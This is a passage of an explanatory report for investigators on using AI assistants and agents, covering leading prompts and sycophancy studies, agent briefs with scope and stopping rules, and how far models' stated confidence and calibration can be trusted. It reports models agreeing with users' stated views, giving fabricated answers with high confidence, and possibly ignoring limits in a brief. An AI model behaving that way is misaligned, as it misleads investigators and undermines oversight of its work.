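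The interviewer's ranking applies fairly well to models, including for questions that lead by assuming something. In the experiment on the Khan Shaykhun attack, the AI search tool that German soldiers used went wrong when they asked which other nations had joined an air strike, because no others had. "Did any other nation take part, and if so which?" would have left room for the answer that none did.

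Three former intelligence officers writing in The Cipher Brief compare AI systems to informants. Two of them had once run well-placed sources whose reports checked out for months, but the sources had learned what the analysts wanted to hear and were filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses. The officers recommend treating a model as they would now treat such a source, by breaking the task into small questions, asking what assumptions the answer depends on and what would change it, and looking for alternatives before settling on a conclusion. They also recommend writing down the exact prompt and what the investigator believes apart from the AI's answer. Their advice is based on experience; they say they aren't AI experts, and they offer no data.

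The comparison with people fails in two ways. A suspect wants to stay out of prison and an informant may want money or revenge, so interviewers study motives and sometimes approach a subject indirectly to get past their guard. A model has no stake in whether the official is guilty. It tends to agree with whatever view the user has expressed, and asking why it would lie doesn't help the investigator. The officers suggest replacing "What should we do?" with a question about what a sceptic would weigh against a recommendation. That is probably good advice because it asks for contrary evidence, rather than because it is indirect.

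The other difference is that a model in a new session has no trace of the previous conversation, provided that the product's memory feature is off and the session has no access to earlier notes. Loftus and Palmer's students could not be questioned again as if they had never heard the word "smashed", but an investigator can ask a model the same question in different wordings, using a new session for each, and compare the answers.

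Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, built a measure on this kind of comparison. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes, after a hint towards yes) / P(yes, after a hint towards no) ]

A score of 0 means that the model ignores hints, and a score of 1 means that it says yes ten times as often after a hint towards yes as after a hint towards no. The test covered six models and 500 items from each of three collections. On moral disputes posted to Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3, and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, a ratio of about 3.3. Hints phrased as confident commands had the largest effects. On debating questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contradict users who sounded certain, so models can also err by disagreeing with the user.

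An investigator can run a small version of this test by hinting in one session that the official controls the supplier and in another that the official doesn't. If the answer follows the hint, it reflects the prompt more than the facts about the supplier. If the answer stays the same, the hint didn't cause it, but the model may still have made the same mistake twice.

### The supplier question in three wordings

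These prompts all concern the same suspicion and the same files.

| Wording | What it invites |
|---|---|
| "I'm convinced the official controls this supplier through a brother-in-law. Find the evidence." | A list of everything that fits. Payments to the official's household will appear as signs of ownership, though they would fit bribery equally well. |
| "We suspect the official controls this supplier. Is that right?" | A verdict that leans towards the suspicion, on whichever meaning of "controls" the model happens to choose. |
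| "List everyone who owns shares in this supplier, signs for its bank account or appoints its directors. Give the document and page for each. If the files name nobody for one of these roles, state that." | A set of records that a person can check, including any gaps. |

The wording that begins "I'm convinced" combines a stated conviction with a command, two of the strongest triggers in the experiments. "We suspect" still puts an opinion before the question, though it sounds much more careful.

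A drawback of the neutral wording is that the model isn't told who the official's relatives are, so it can't point out that one of the shareholders is a cousin with a different surname. The investigator can compare the names with a family tree afterwards, or give the model the family tree in a later session and ask for every match. Keeping the tasks separate means the list of shareholders is complete before anyone's suspicions can influence it.

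### A working sequence

The experiments and the officers' advice can be combined into a routine for questions that matter. Some of its steps rest on practice alone.

| Step | In the supplier case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision that the answer serves | "The investigator must decide whether to apply for the supplier's bank records." | Practice alone |
| Split the question | Ask separately about shares, bank signatures and the power to appoint directors. | Practice alone |
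| Ask for rival explanations and contrary evidence | "What would these files contain if the supplier had won its contracts on price?" | Experiments on agreement, not on accuracy |
| Ask for sources | Require a document and page for every claim. | Experiments with users, mixed results |
| Ask what is missing | "Which files would not open? Which questions do the files leave unanswered?" | Practice alone |
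| Ask again without the hypothesis | Put the neutral question in a fresh session. | Indirect support from experiments |

Stating the decision helps to settle what counts as an answer. A conflict-of-interest rule may cover shares held by a relative, while a fraud charge may require proof that the official gave the orders. Since high stakes hardly changed accuracy in the factual experiment, any benefit should come from this kind of detail, not from stressing the importance of the case. The investigator should also leave out the outcome they hope for, because a statement like "We need grounds for a warrant" acts as a leading question.

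The officers recommend splitting a task because small answers are easier to verify. The work on sycophancy suggests another reason to split, since a request only to list bank signatories doesn't reveal which name the investigator hopes to find. But splitting can hide connections. If one session lists the signatories and another lists the official's landlords, neither list will show that a name appears in both, so someone has to combine the results.

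The evidence for asking about the opposing view is stronger. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models ten worked examples of a procedure to follow before deciding on an answer. The model identifies what the user's remark suggests, considers what it would answer if the remark had pointed the other way, works out an answer from general knowledge, and then gives the answer it would reach if it ignored the remark. With highly confident users, Claude Opus 4.6's score on debating questions fell from 1.40, which means it said yes about 25 times as often after a hint towards yes, to 0.02, which means it hardly reacted to the hint. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models and made others worse.

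That comparison was somewhat unfair to the plain instruction, because models given it had to reply with a single word while the others could reason through five steps. The procedure also made Claude Haiku 4.5 contradict users even more. A simple instruction worked better in *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), which tested nine open-weight models on social and moral dilemmas. Asking for independent judgment tended to reduce sycophancy, while asking for reassurance often increased it. An investigator loses nothing by asking for independent judgment, but shouldn't rely on it.

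Asking for rival explanations is also risky, because generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, as *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* points out. A model asked for ten theories about the supplier will produce ten, whether or not the files support them. It is more useful to ask for a record that would exist only if one particular theory were true.

Asking for sources gives the investigator something to check, though people don't always check it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sources helped people reject wrong answers from language models but also made them less willing to ask follow-up questions. In the paper's own experiment, participants opened the sources for fewer than half of the answers. The answers with planted mistakes reported their sources accurately but then recommended something that broke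 the user's requirements, so opening the sources wouldn't have exposed the mistakes.

Asking what is missing matters because a model works only with what it receives. Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst who now works for an AI company, describes an analyst who pastes the body of a report into an AI system. He argues in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* that the analyst knows what the pasted text left out, but the colleague who reviews the result doesn't. The investigator can also ask for a confidence figure, though its value depends on how well calibrated the model is.

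The evidence for using a fresh session comes from the experiments that compared answers given with and without the user's opinion. Those experiments didn't test starting a fresh session after a long conversation about a case, which is how an investigator would use it. If the new answer differs from the old one, the investigator should go back to the documents instead of choosing the more convincing answer. The whole sequence takes time, so it is best kept for answers that would change what happens next in the case.

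### When the model asks the questions

Some assistants now ask the user to clarify a request before they answer it, which should help when the request is vague. An assistant that asks "Do you mean legal ownership or practical control?" has found a real ambiguity in the supplier question. But Zheng and colleagues found that answering such questions also changes how people treat the assistant's answer.

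Researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with written requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. The researchers had prepared all the assistant's replies in advance, and two of the three replies each participant received broke one of the requirements.

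| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Answering questions made participants more likely to accept the assistant's replies in general. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty replies was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so participants didn't become noticeably worse at telling good replies from bad ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies matched the preferences they had just expressed. But they also accepted more faulty replies, and their overall trust in the assistant was no higher, so they may not have noticed that they were relying on it more.

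People who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the task it had asked about. Of these people, 60% accepted a reply with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In the smart lock task, for instance, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, follow the user's preference, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline.

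None of the participants was doing investigative work, and a wrong smart lock is a minor problem, but the same thing could easily happen with invoices. An assistant might ask whether to sort the payments by date or by amount, and the investigator, pleased to get a list in the right order, might overlook that it includes payments from outside the period under investigation. A sensible habit is to answer the assistant's questions and then compare the result with the original request, starting with the parts the assistant asked about.

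### Briefing an agent

An investigator who asks a question can read the answer and ask a follow-up. An agent given a task makes many smaller decisions on its own, so its instructions have to cover choices the investigator won't be there to make.

*AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's in-house journal in September 2026 by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers can't attend another country's private deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate both gathering the information and making sense of it. An analyst who briefs an AI agent delegates part of that job again. Like the policymaker, the analyst then reads conclusions drawn from material they haven't seen, but they remain answerable to the policymaker for those conclusions.

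*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as dividing up a task, transferring authority and responsibility, and specifying roles and boundaries clearly. It argues that existing methods rely on simple rules of thumb and work badly when circumstances change or something fails unexpectedly. An investigator's brief should therefore also cover what the agent does when the work doesn't go to plan.

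A brief for the supplier case might read:

- Scope: find out who owns, finances or directs the supplier. Secret ownership, bribery and fair competition are all possible explanations. Cover the period from January 2022 to December 2025.
- Sources allowed: the company register, the 4,000 invoices and the contract files. Do not contact anyone, log in to any account or search social media.
- Stopping rule: stop after checking every shareholder, director and bank signatory, or after opening 500 documents. Stop early and ask if the trail leads to a person or a set of records outside this brief.
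- Report back: list every search, including those that found nothing. Name the companies examined and give the reason for dropping each one. Give a document and page for each finding, the best evidence against it, and any file that would not open.

The scope mentions the suspicion of secret ownership because an agent needs to know the purpose of a search to make sensible choices, though this may seem to contradict the advice to leave hypotheses out. An investigator who hides the purpose completely may get an irrelevant report. A reasonable compromise is to list the possible explanations without saying which one the investigator favours. The experiments on sycophancy used single prompts, so it is unclear how much a stated suspicion would bias a long search. The effect could be larger than in a single answer, because each choice about where to look limits what the agent can find next.

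Some limits on sources are legal. A detective may have permission to read the supplier's invoices but not its director's private messages, and needs to tell an agent with access to both which it may read. Blocking access with technical controls is safer than forbidding it in the brief, since a model can fail to follow instructions.

A brief most easily becomes a leading question through its stopping rule. "Stop when you find the link to the official" ends the search at the first evidence that fits. An agent that stopped at a random hit from the matching tool described earlier would almost always have a false lead. A rule based on how much the agent has covered, as in the brief above, doesn't reward it for finding what the investigator expected.

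What the agent reports back determines what anyone can check later. The Cipher Brief's argument that finished intelligence reports lose the alternatives their writers considered applies with more force to an agent, because no analyst was present to remember them. Suitor lists five things that should stay attached to a piece of intelligence work whenever it changes hands:

- the customer's original question and the gaps that remain
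- where the reporting came from and its known limitations
- the evidence for and against the judgment, with the assumptions behind it
- earlier judgments and unanswered questions
- a record of what the AI proposed and what a person accepted or rejected

His company sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, and neither he nor The Cipher Brief reports a test of whether such records lead to better decisions. The records also take time to read. An investigator who asks for a record of every search should therefore ask for a one-page summary too, with a reference to the log beside each finding, so they can check a doubtful claim by opening one entry instead of reading them all.

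## What does a machine's stated confidence mean, and how far can it be relied on?

An AI system often attaches a figure or phrase to its output to indicate confidence. If an assistant returns a company's name with "0.93" beside it, the figure might mean that two names look alike or that a program trained on past fraud cases scores the company highly. It might also be only a language model's plausible continuation of its text. Investigators may see six kinds of signal, none of which shows everything they would like to know.

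| Signal | How it arises | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Software turns two names, faces or fingerprints into sets of numbers and measures how close they are. | How likely it is that both belong to the same person |
| Classifier's probability | A program that has learned from labelled examples, such as real and false invoices, converts the features of a new one into a figure from 0 to 1. | Whether the new invoices resemble the ones it learned from |
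| Likelihood ratio | An examiner or a program divides the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. | How probable the hypothesis is |
| Stated percentage | A language model writes a number in the same way as it writes the rest of its answer. | Whether any calculation lies behind the number |
| Verbal hedge | A language model writes "probably" or "it appears that". | What percentage the phrase stands for |
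| Agreement across repeated answers | Someone puts the same question to a model many times and counts how often the answers match. | Whether the usual answer is right |

A similarity score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance of a match. Vendors use different scales, and a score that only one person in a village reaches may be reached by dozens in a national file. A classifier's figure looks like a probability, but it depends on the examples the classifier learned from. If half the invoices it learned from were false, but only 1% of a real supplier's are, its estimates of the chance that an invoice is false will usually be far too high.

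People often misread likelihood ratios. Suppose a partial fingerprint is 1,000 times more probable if the supplier's director left it than if somebody else did. It doesn't follow that the director probably left it, because that also depends on how many other people could have.

Agreement between a model's answers takes more work to measure. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) generate extra answers to a question and have another model check whether each one contradicts a given sentence in the original answer. If two of ten contradict it, the sentence scores 0.8. The score shows how consistent the model's answers are, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

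Training a model to judge its own accuracy may not remove this weakness. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions tracked the models' real accuracy on questions close to the training material, but in other subjects they tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer, right or wrong. A fraud file is likely to be far from anything in such training.

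### Likelihood and the basis for it

*ICD 203*, the analytic standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires American intelligence analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. A single confidence figure combines the two. The basis includes how complete and recent the information is, what access the sources had, and whether somebody may be trying to deceive the analyst.

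For example, two analysts might both put the chance that the official controls the supplier at 60%. One has read full bank and share records that point both ways, and the other has only an anonymous letter. The analyst with the letter should have much less confidence in the basis for their estimate, and one new document could change that estimate a lot.

ODNI prescribes seven grades of likelihood, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Analysts should also note what causes the uncertainty, how far a judgment depends on assumptions, and what would change it. According to the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require in 2004 that agencies evaluate how their reports express uncertainty. ICD 203, which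 sets out these rules, followed in 2007. ODNI revised it in January 2015, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists that version.

When a language model puts the chance that someone secretly owns a company at 85%, the figure gives only the likelihood, not the strength of the evidence behind it. The same figure could rest on a signed letter appointing the director or on a shared surname. The investigator can ask which documents support the figure, how old they are and what would change it, then read the documents to judge how well they support it.

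Asking the model to put its uncertainty into words is a weaker remedy. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 simulated predictions about events such as floods. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of another seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually picked the same phrases when they saw the same numbers again, but the phrases did not reliably rise and fall with the numbers. The models did substantially worse on certainty than on likelihood, and giving them the summary statistics did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, and the strongest was GPT-5.4.

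### Calculating calibration

To measure calibration, researchers need a batch of answers that they can mark right or wrong. The simplest measure is:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

A positive result means that the system is too sure on average. But a system that is too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others can score close to zero, because the errors cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignore whether the gap is positive or negative, and average the gaps with more weight on larger groups:

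ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total number of answers. In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 too confident |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 not confident enough |

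The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.71, so overall overconfidence is 0.07. This is smaller than the calibration error because underconfidence in one group partly offsets overconfidence in the other.

Neither number measures how well the assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a right answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This batch scores about 0.56. An investigator who accepted the 0.9 answers and checked only the 0.6 answers would miss 15 of the 29 mistakes.

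### Calibrated and still useless

Calibration without discrimination, as in the earlier example of the invoices, is easy to produce. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a million answers, about half of them right, and gave each one a confidence of 0.5. The calibration error was 0.00 and the AUROC was 0.50.

Another of their simulated methods is more worrying because it would pass most tests. It based confidence only on how hard each question was. Its calibration error was 0.01, and its AUROC was a respectable 0.83 because answers to easy questions are more often right. But it gave the same confidence to every answer to the same question. If an assistant named the brother-in-law as the supplier's owner in one session and a cousin in another, this method could show that the question was hard but not which name to believe.

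Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 models, most of them from 2024, and found a milder version of the same fault. Most methods gave similar confidence figures when only the wording changed, but were poor at giving different figures to answers with different meanings.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The invented batch scores 0.218. If the assistant had given 0.71 for every answer, it would have scored 0.206, slightly better than it did with varied figures.

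### What tests of language models have found

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers but were right 79% of the time.

That average obscures the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have known in people since the 1970s, in which accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder. The models were too confident on hard material, such as logic problems from the American law school entrance test, and not confident enough on easier science and reading questions.

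Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, a model estimates the age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the real probability. The models' confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the real probability was about 10%, and about 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

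Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were hardly more accurate (54% against 53%), but their stated confidence better matched how uncertain the question was. However, this is one unusual test, and the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

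All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Test results for models from 2026 are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which a model could get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it. Newer models are therefore not always well calibrated, especially small, cheap ones.

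*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used a task closer to an investigator's work. Six models each answered 41 questions three times by searching a folder of invented financial documents. In one condition, the folder held only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, it also held many irrelevant ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% of them were right, with or without the irrelevant documents. Its confidence was too high and varied too little to help anyone choose which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 did better on both counts. With the irrelevant documents present, the answers it rated 90 or more had an average confidence of 93.5 and 89% were right, while only 65% of those it rated in the 80s were right. An investigator could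 reasonably have checked everything Fable 5 rated below 90, though the 65% figure is based on only 26 answers.

When the evidence was buried, the six models together gave confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence figure. But Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, found that the automatic marking had rejected some right answers because of how they were written, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under provisional corrected marking, the share fell to about half. The models were therefore probably less overconfident than the headline figures suggest, but they still made many confident mistakes.

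The test also shows how the hard-easy effect could hurt investigations that need many linked look-ups, such as tracing a supplier through several holding companies. With irrelevant documents present, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that needed five.

Doctors still appear to be better than AI models at knowing when not to give a confident answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported in July 2026 on a test of 16 models with 200 radiology cases. Confident right answers earned the most points, confident wrong ones lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro named the right diagnosis more often than any other model, and nearly as often as the radiologists,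 but scored below Claude Fable 5 once confidence counted. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

There is also evidence of good calibration. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models available in August 2025 on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. High-confidence answers were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as the models reported more uncertainty. The exams are public, so some models may have seen the questions before. The best models got over 94% of the questions right.

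These results are easier to reconcile if the difficulty of the questions matters as much as the model. High confidence is usually safe to trust on exam questions, because most answers to them are right anyway. Investigators can't count on similar results when a model has to find a hidden owner in unfamiliar documents, so they need results from material like their own.

### How the question changes the figure

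The confidence a model states also depends on when and how someone asks for it. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, had them answer it, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table gives the calibration error for the estimates made before and after answering.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
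|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Asking a model for its confidence after it had answered usually worked better than asking before, as one would expect, since the model then has an answer to examine. Claude's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.50, no better than chance, before answering to 0.79 after. But on logic puzzles its calibration got worse after it had answered. When the models made things up, their confidence stayed high afterwards, so asking at that point did not expose the fabrications.

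Kale also tested the models in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the questions made little difference to calibration, but calibration was much worse on 201 questions about local events that native speakers had written from regional news. Investigators' questions about obscure people and small firms are more like these local questions than like trivia.

Some software calculates a confidence score from probabilities inside the model instead of asking the model to state one. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next, and developers can combine these into a score for the whole answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that this score depends heavily on the text before the answer, so it may be less objective than it looks. They took fixed answers from five small open models and measured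 the scores after different prompts. The same answers, with the same accuracy, averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

This change also reversed which was better calibrated, the token score or the stated percentage, in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. A vendor's claim that one method beats the other therefore means little without the exact prompt.

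Kim and Kang also found that when they supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, the models barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. An investigator who asks an assistant "How likely is it that the brother-in-law owns the supplier?" may get a similar figure when asking the same question about the cousin. Asking about each in a separate session would show whether the figures differ. Kim and Kang tested models much smaller than the leading ones, so the result may not hold for those.

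The confidence behind a hedge varies with the task. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and measured how much a model's repeated answers typically agreed when it used a given phrase, such as "it is likely that". They then used those values to predict agreement on new questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average for questions from the same set but by 0.26 for questions from another. "Probably" in a model's summary of invoices may therefore not reflect the same confidence as "probably" in its legal analysis.

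Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For several models, the consistency dropped sharply when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. A hedge may therefore be a useful warning, but an investigator shouldn't read much into the choice between "possibly" and "probably".

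An investigator using an agent may want to know partway through a long job whether it is going well. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of a programming task. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they learned more about the task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models, up to version 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. These models are a year or more old, but an agent's growing confidence after 200 documents is still poor evidence that it is on the right track unless someone has tested that agent on similar jobs.

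### A match among a million companies

The earlier search of the register, which returned almost nothing but false leads, assumed that the companies sought were there to find. In practice the investigator may not know even that, since the official could have used a foreign company. The figures below are invented:

- The register holds 1,000,000 companies.
- The tool wrongly matches 1 in every 100,000 companies that have no link to the official.
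- There is a 50% chance that the hidden company is in the register.
- If it is there, the tool has a 90% chance of finding it.

The investigator should expect about 10 false matches (1,000,000 × 1/100,000) and 0.45 true ones (0.5 × 0.9), so about 4% of matches (0.45 / 10.45) are true.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this tool clears 99.999% of unconnected companies. Its likelihood ratio is also impressive, because a match is 90,000 times more probable for the hidden company than for any other. But before approaching a director, the investigator wants to know the chance that a particular match is correct, and neither figure gives it.

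A match from the same tool, with the same score, would be far more reliable on a shorter list. Suppose other evidence had narrowed the search to 200 companies, again with a 50% chance that the hidden one was among them. The investigator would expect 0.002 false matches and 0.45 true ones, so more than 99% of matches would be true.

A search that returns only false matches is still informative. If the investigator checks every match in the full register and all are false, the chance that the company is in the register falls from 50% to about 9%, the chance that it is there but the tool missed it.

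### Testing a system on closed cases

An agency can use old cases to check how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the agency's own files, which published tests can't measure. The agency picks questions that later evidence settled, such as who owned a company, and gives the model only the material that investigators had at the time. The agency should avoid cases that made the news, because the model may have learned the outcome in training. It should also include questions whose right answer is "nobody" or "the files don't show this", since a model that always finds something would otherwise look better than it is.

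Everyone running the test should use the same model version and wording, and ask for confidence at the same point, because these choices can change the figure a lot. Staff then mark the answers without seeing the confidence figures, using rules agreed beforehand. The trouble with "$8.4M" in Sánchez's test shows why those rules matter. The agency can then group the answers by confidence and calculate the measures above separately for each kind of question, because a system may deserve trust when it reads invoices but very little when it identifies owners.

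The groups have to be large enough to give a useful estimate of accuracy. If 45 of 50 answers at 90% confidence are right, the system's true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 200 answers at the same success rate, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. Repeated questions about one case add less information than the same number of questions about different cases, because one misleading document can cause errors in all the answers.

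A modest number of marked answers can still improve a model's confidence figures. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) described how the company Verne tested a model called Jev, which sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Verne used 50 marked messages to fit a "temperature", a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and this cut the calibration error by a third. Sorting bank messages is much simpler than an investigation. A correction like this also barely changes how answers rank by confidence, so it can't fix a system that gives wrong answers as much confidence as right ones.

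Testing a system on closed cases can also bias the results, because solved cases are probably easier than open ones. The hard-easy effect suggests that the system will look better calibrated on closed cases than it would on open ones, or even too cautious. An agency can reduce this bias by including cases that stayed unsolved for years until a confession or leaked document settled them. It also has to repeat the test when the vendor updates the model, since the old results apply to a system its investigators no longer use.

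## How well do people judge a machine's accuracy, and their own when using it?

Most investigators never see figures for a model's calibration. They read a few paragraphs of fluent text and form an impression of how likely it is to be right. Researchers can use calibration error and AUROC to score both that impression and the model's own confidence, then compare the results.

### What people infer from an explanation

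In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues made this comparison with 301 people recruited online in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

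For the multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer, relative to the other letters. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". Human confidence was a participant's estimate of the chance that an answer was right. Each participant made these estimates after reading the model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions, without seeing the model's confidence.

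In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' ordinary style.

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence would be higher for the right one about three times in four, and people's confidence about six times in ten. Steyvers and his colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, with people's calibration error much larger than the model's own for all three models. People's error with GPT-3.5 was about 0.29. On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy.

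The models therefore held information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. This may be because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed answers.

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and in length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. People sensibly gave lower estimates when the model sounded unsure, but they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A full page about the supplier will probably feel more reliable to an investigator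 than a single line, even if it isn't.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, using only the ratings from cases where the two happened to agree. Both gaps narrowed, although people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'. This was a simulation, since no participant worked through a full set of matched explanations.

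Matching the wording did not improve people's own answers. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overruled a model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Investigators have one advantage, which is that they can check the company register if they recognise that an answer about the supplier is doubtful.

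Experiments with newer models have not measured both gaps in the same way, but they give some idea of whether people can spot errors. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write true and false answers to the same questions. The 599 participants rated the false answers as less accurate, so they could to some extent tell true from false, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. They also gave a system's answers no extra credit when it sometimes refused. An agency that chose an assistant based on staff satisfaction could therefore reject the more careful one. However, the models wrote their false answers on request, and people may find accidental errors easier or harder to notice.

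### Percentages, labels and hedges

Software could display the model's confidence beside each answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on 5,151 American adults. Several of the researchers were at Meta at the time.

Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most answers appeared above a label reading high or low confidence, the same information in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons for sources. Some people saw the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw only the answer.

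People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average on a five-point scale, and wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low averaged 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. The indicator's format made little difference. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings, though most of the eight people interviewed beforehand said they preferred percentages.

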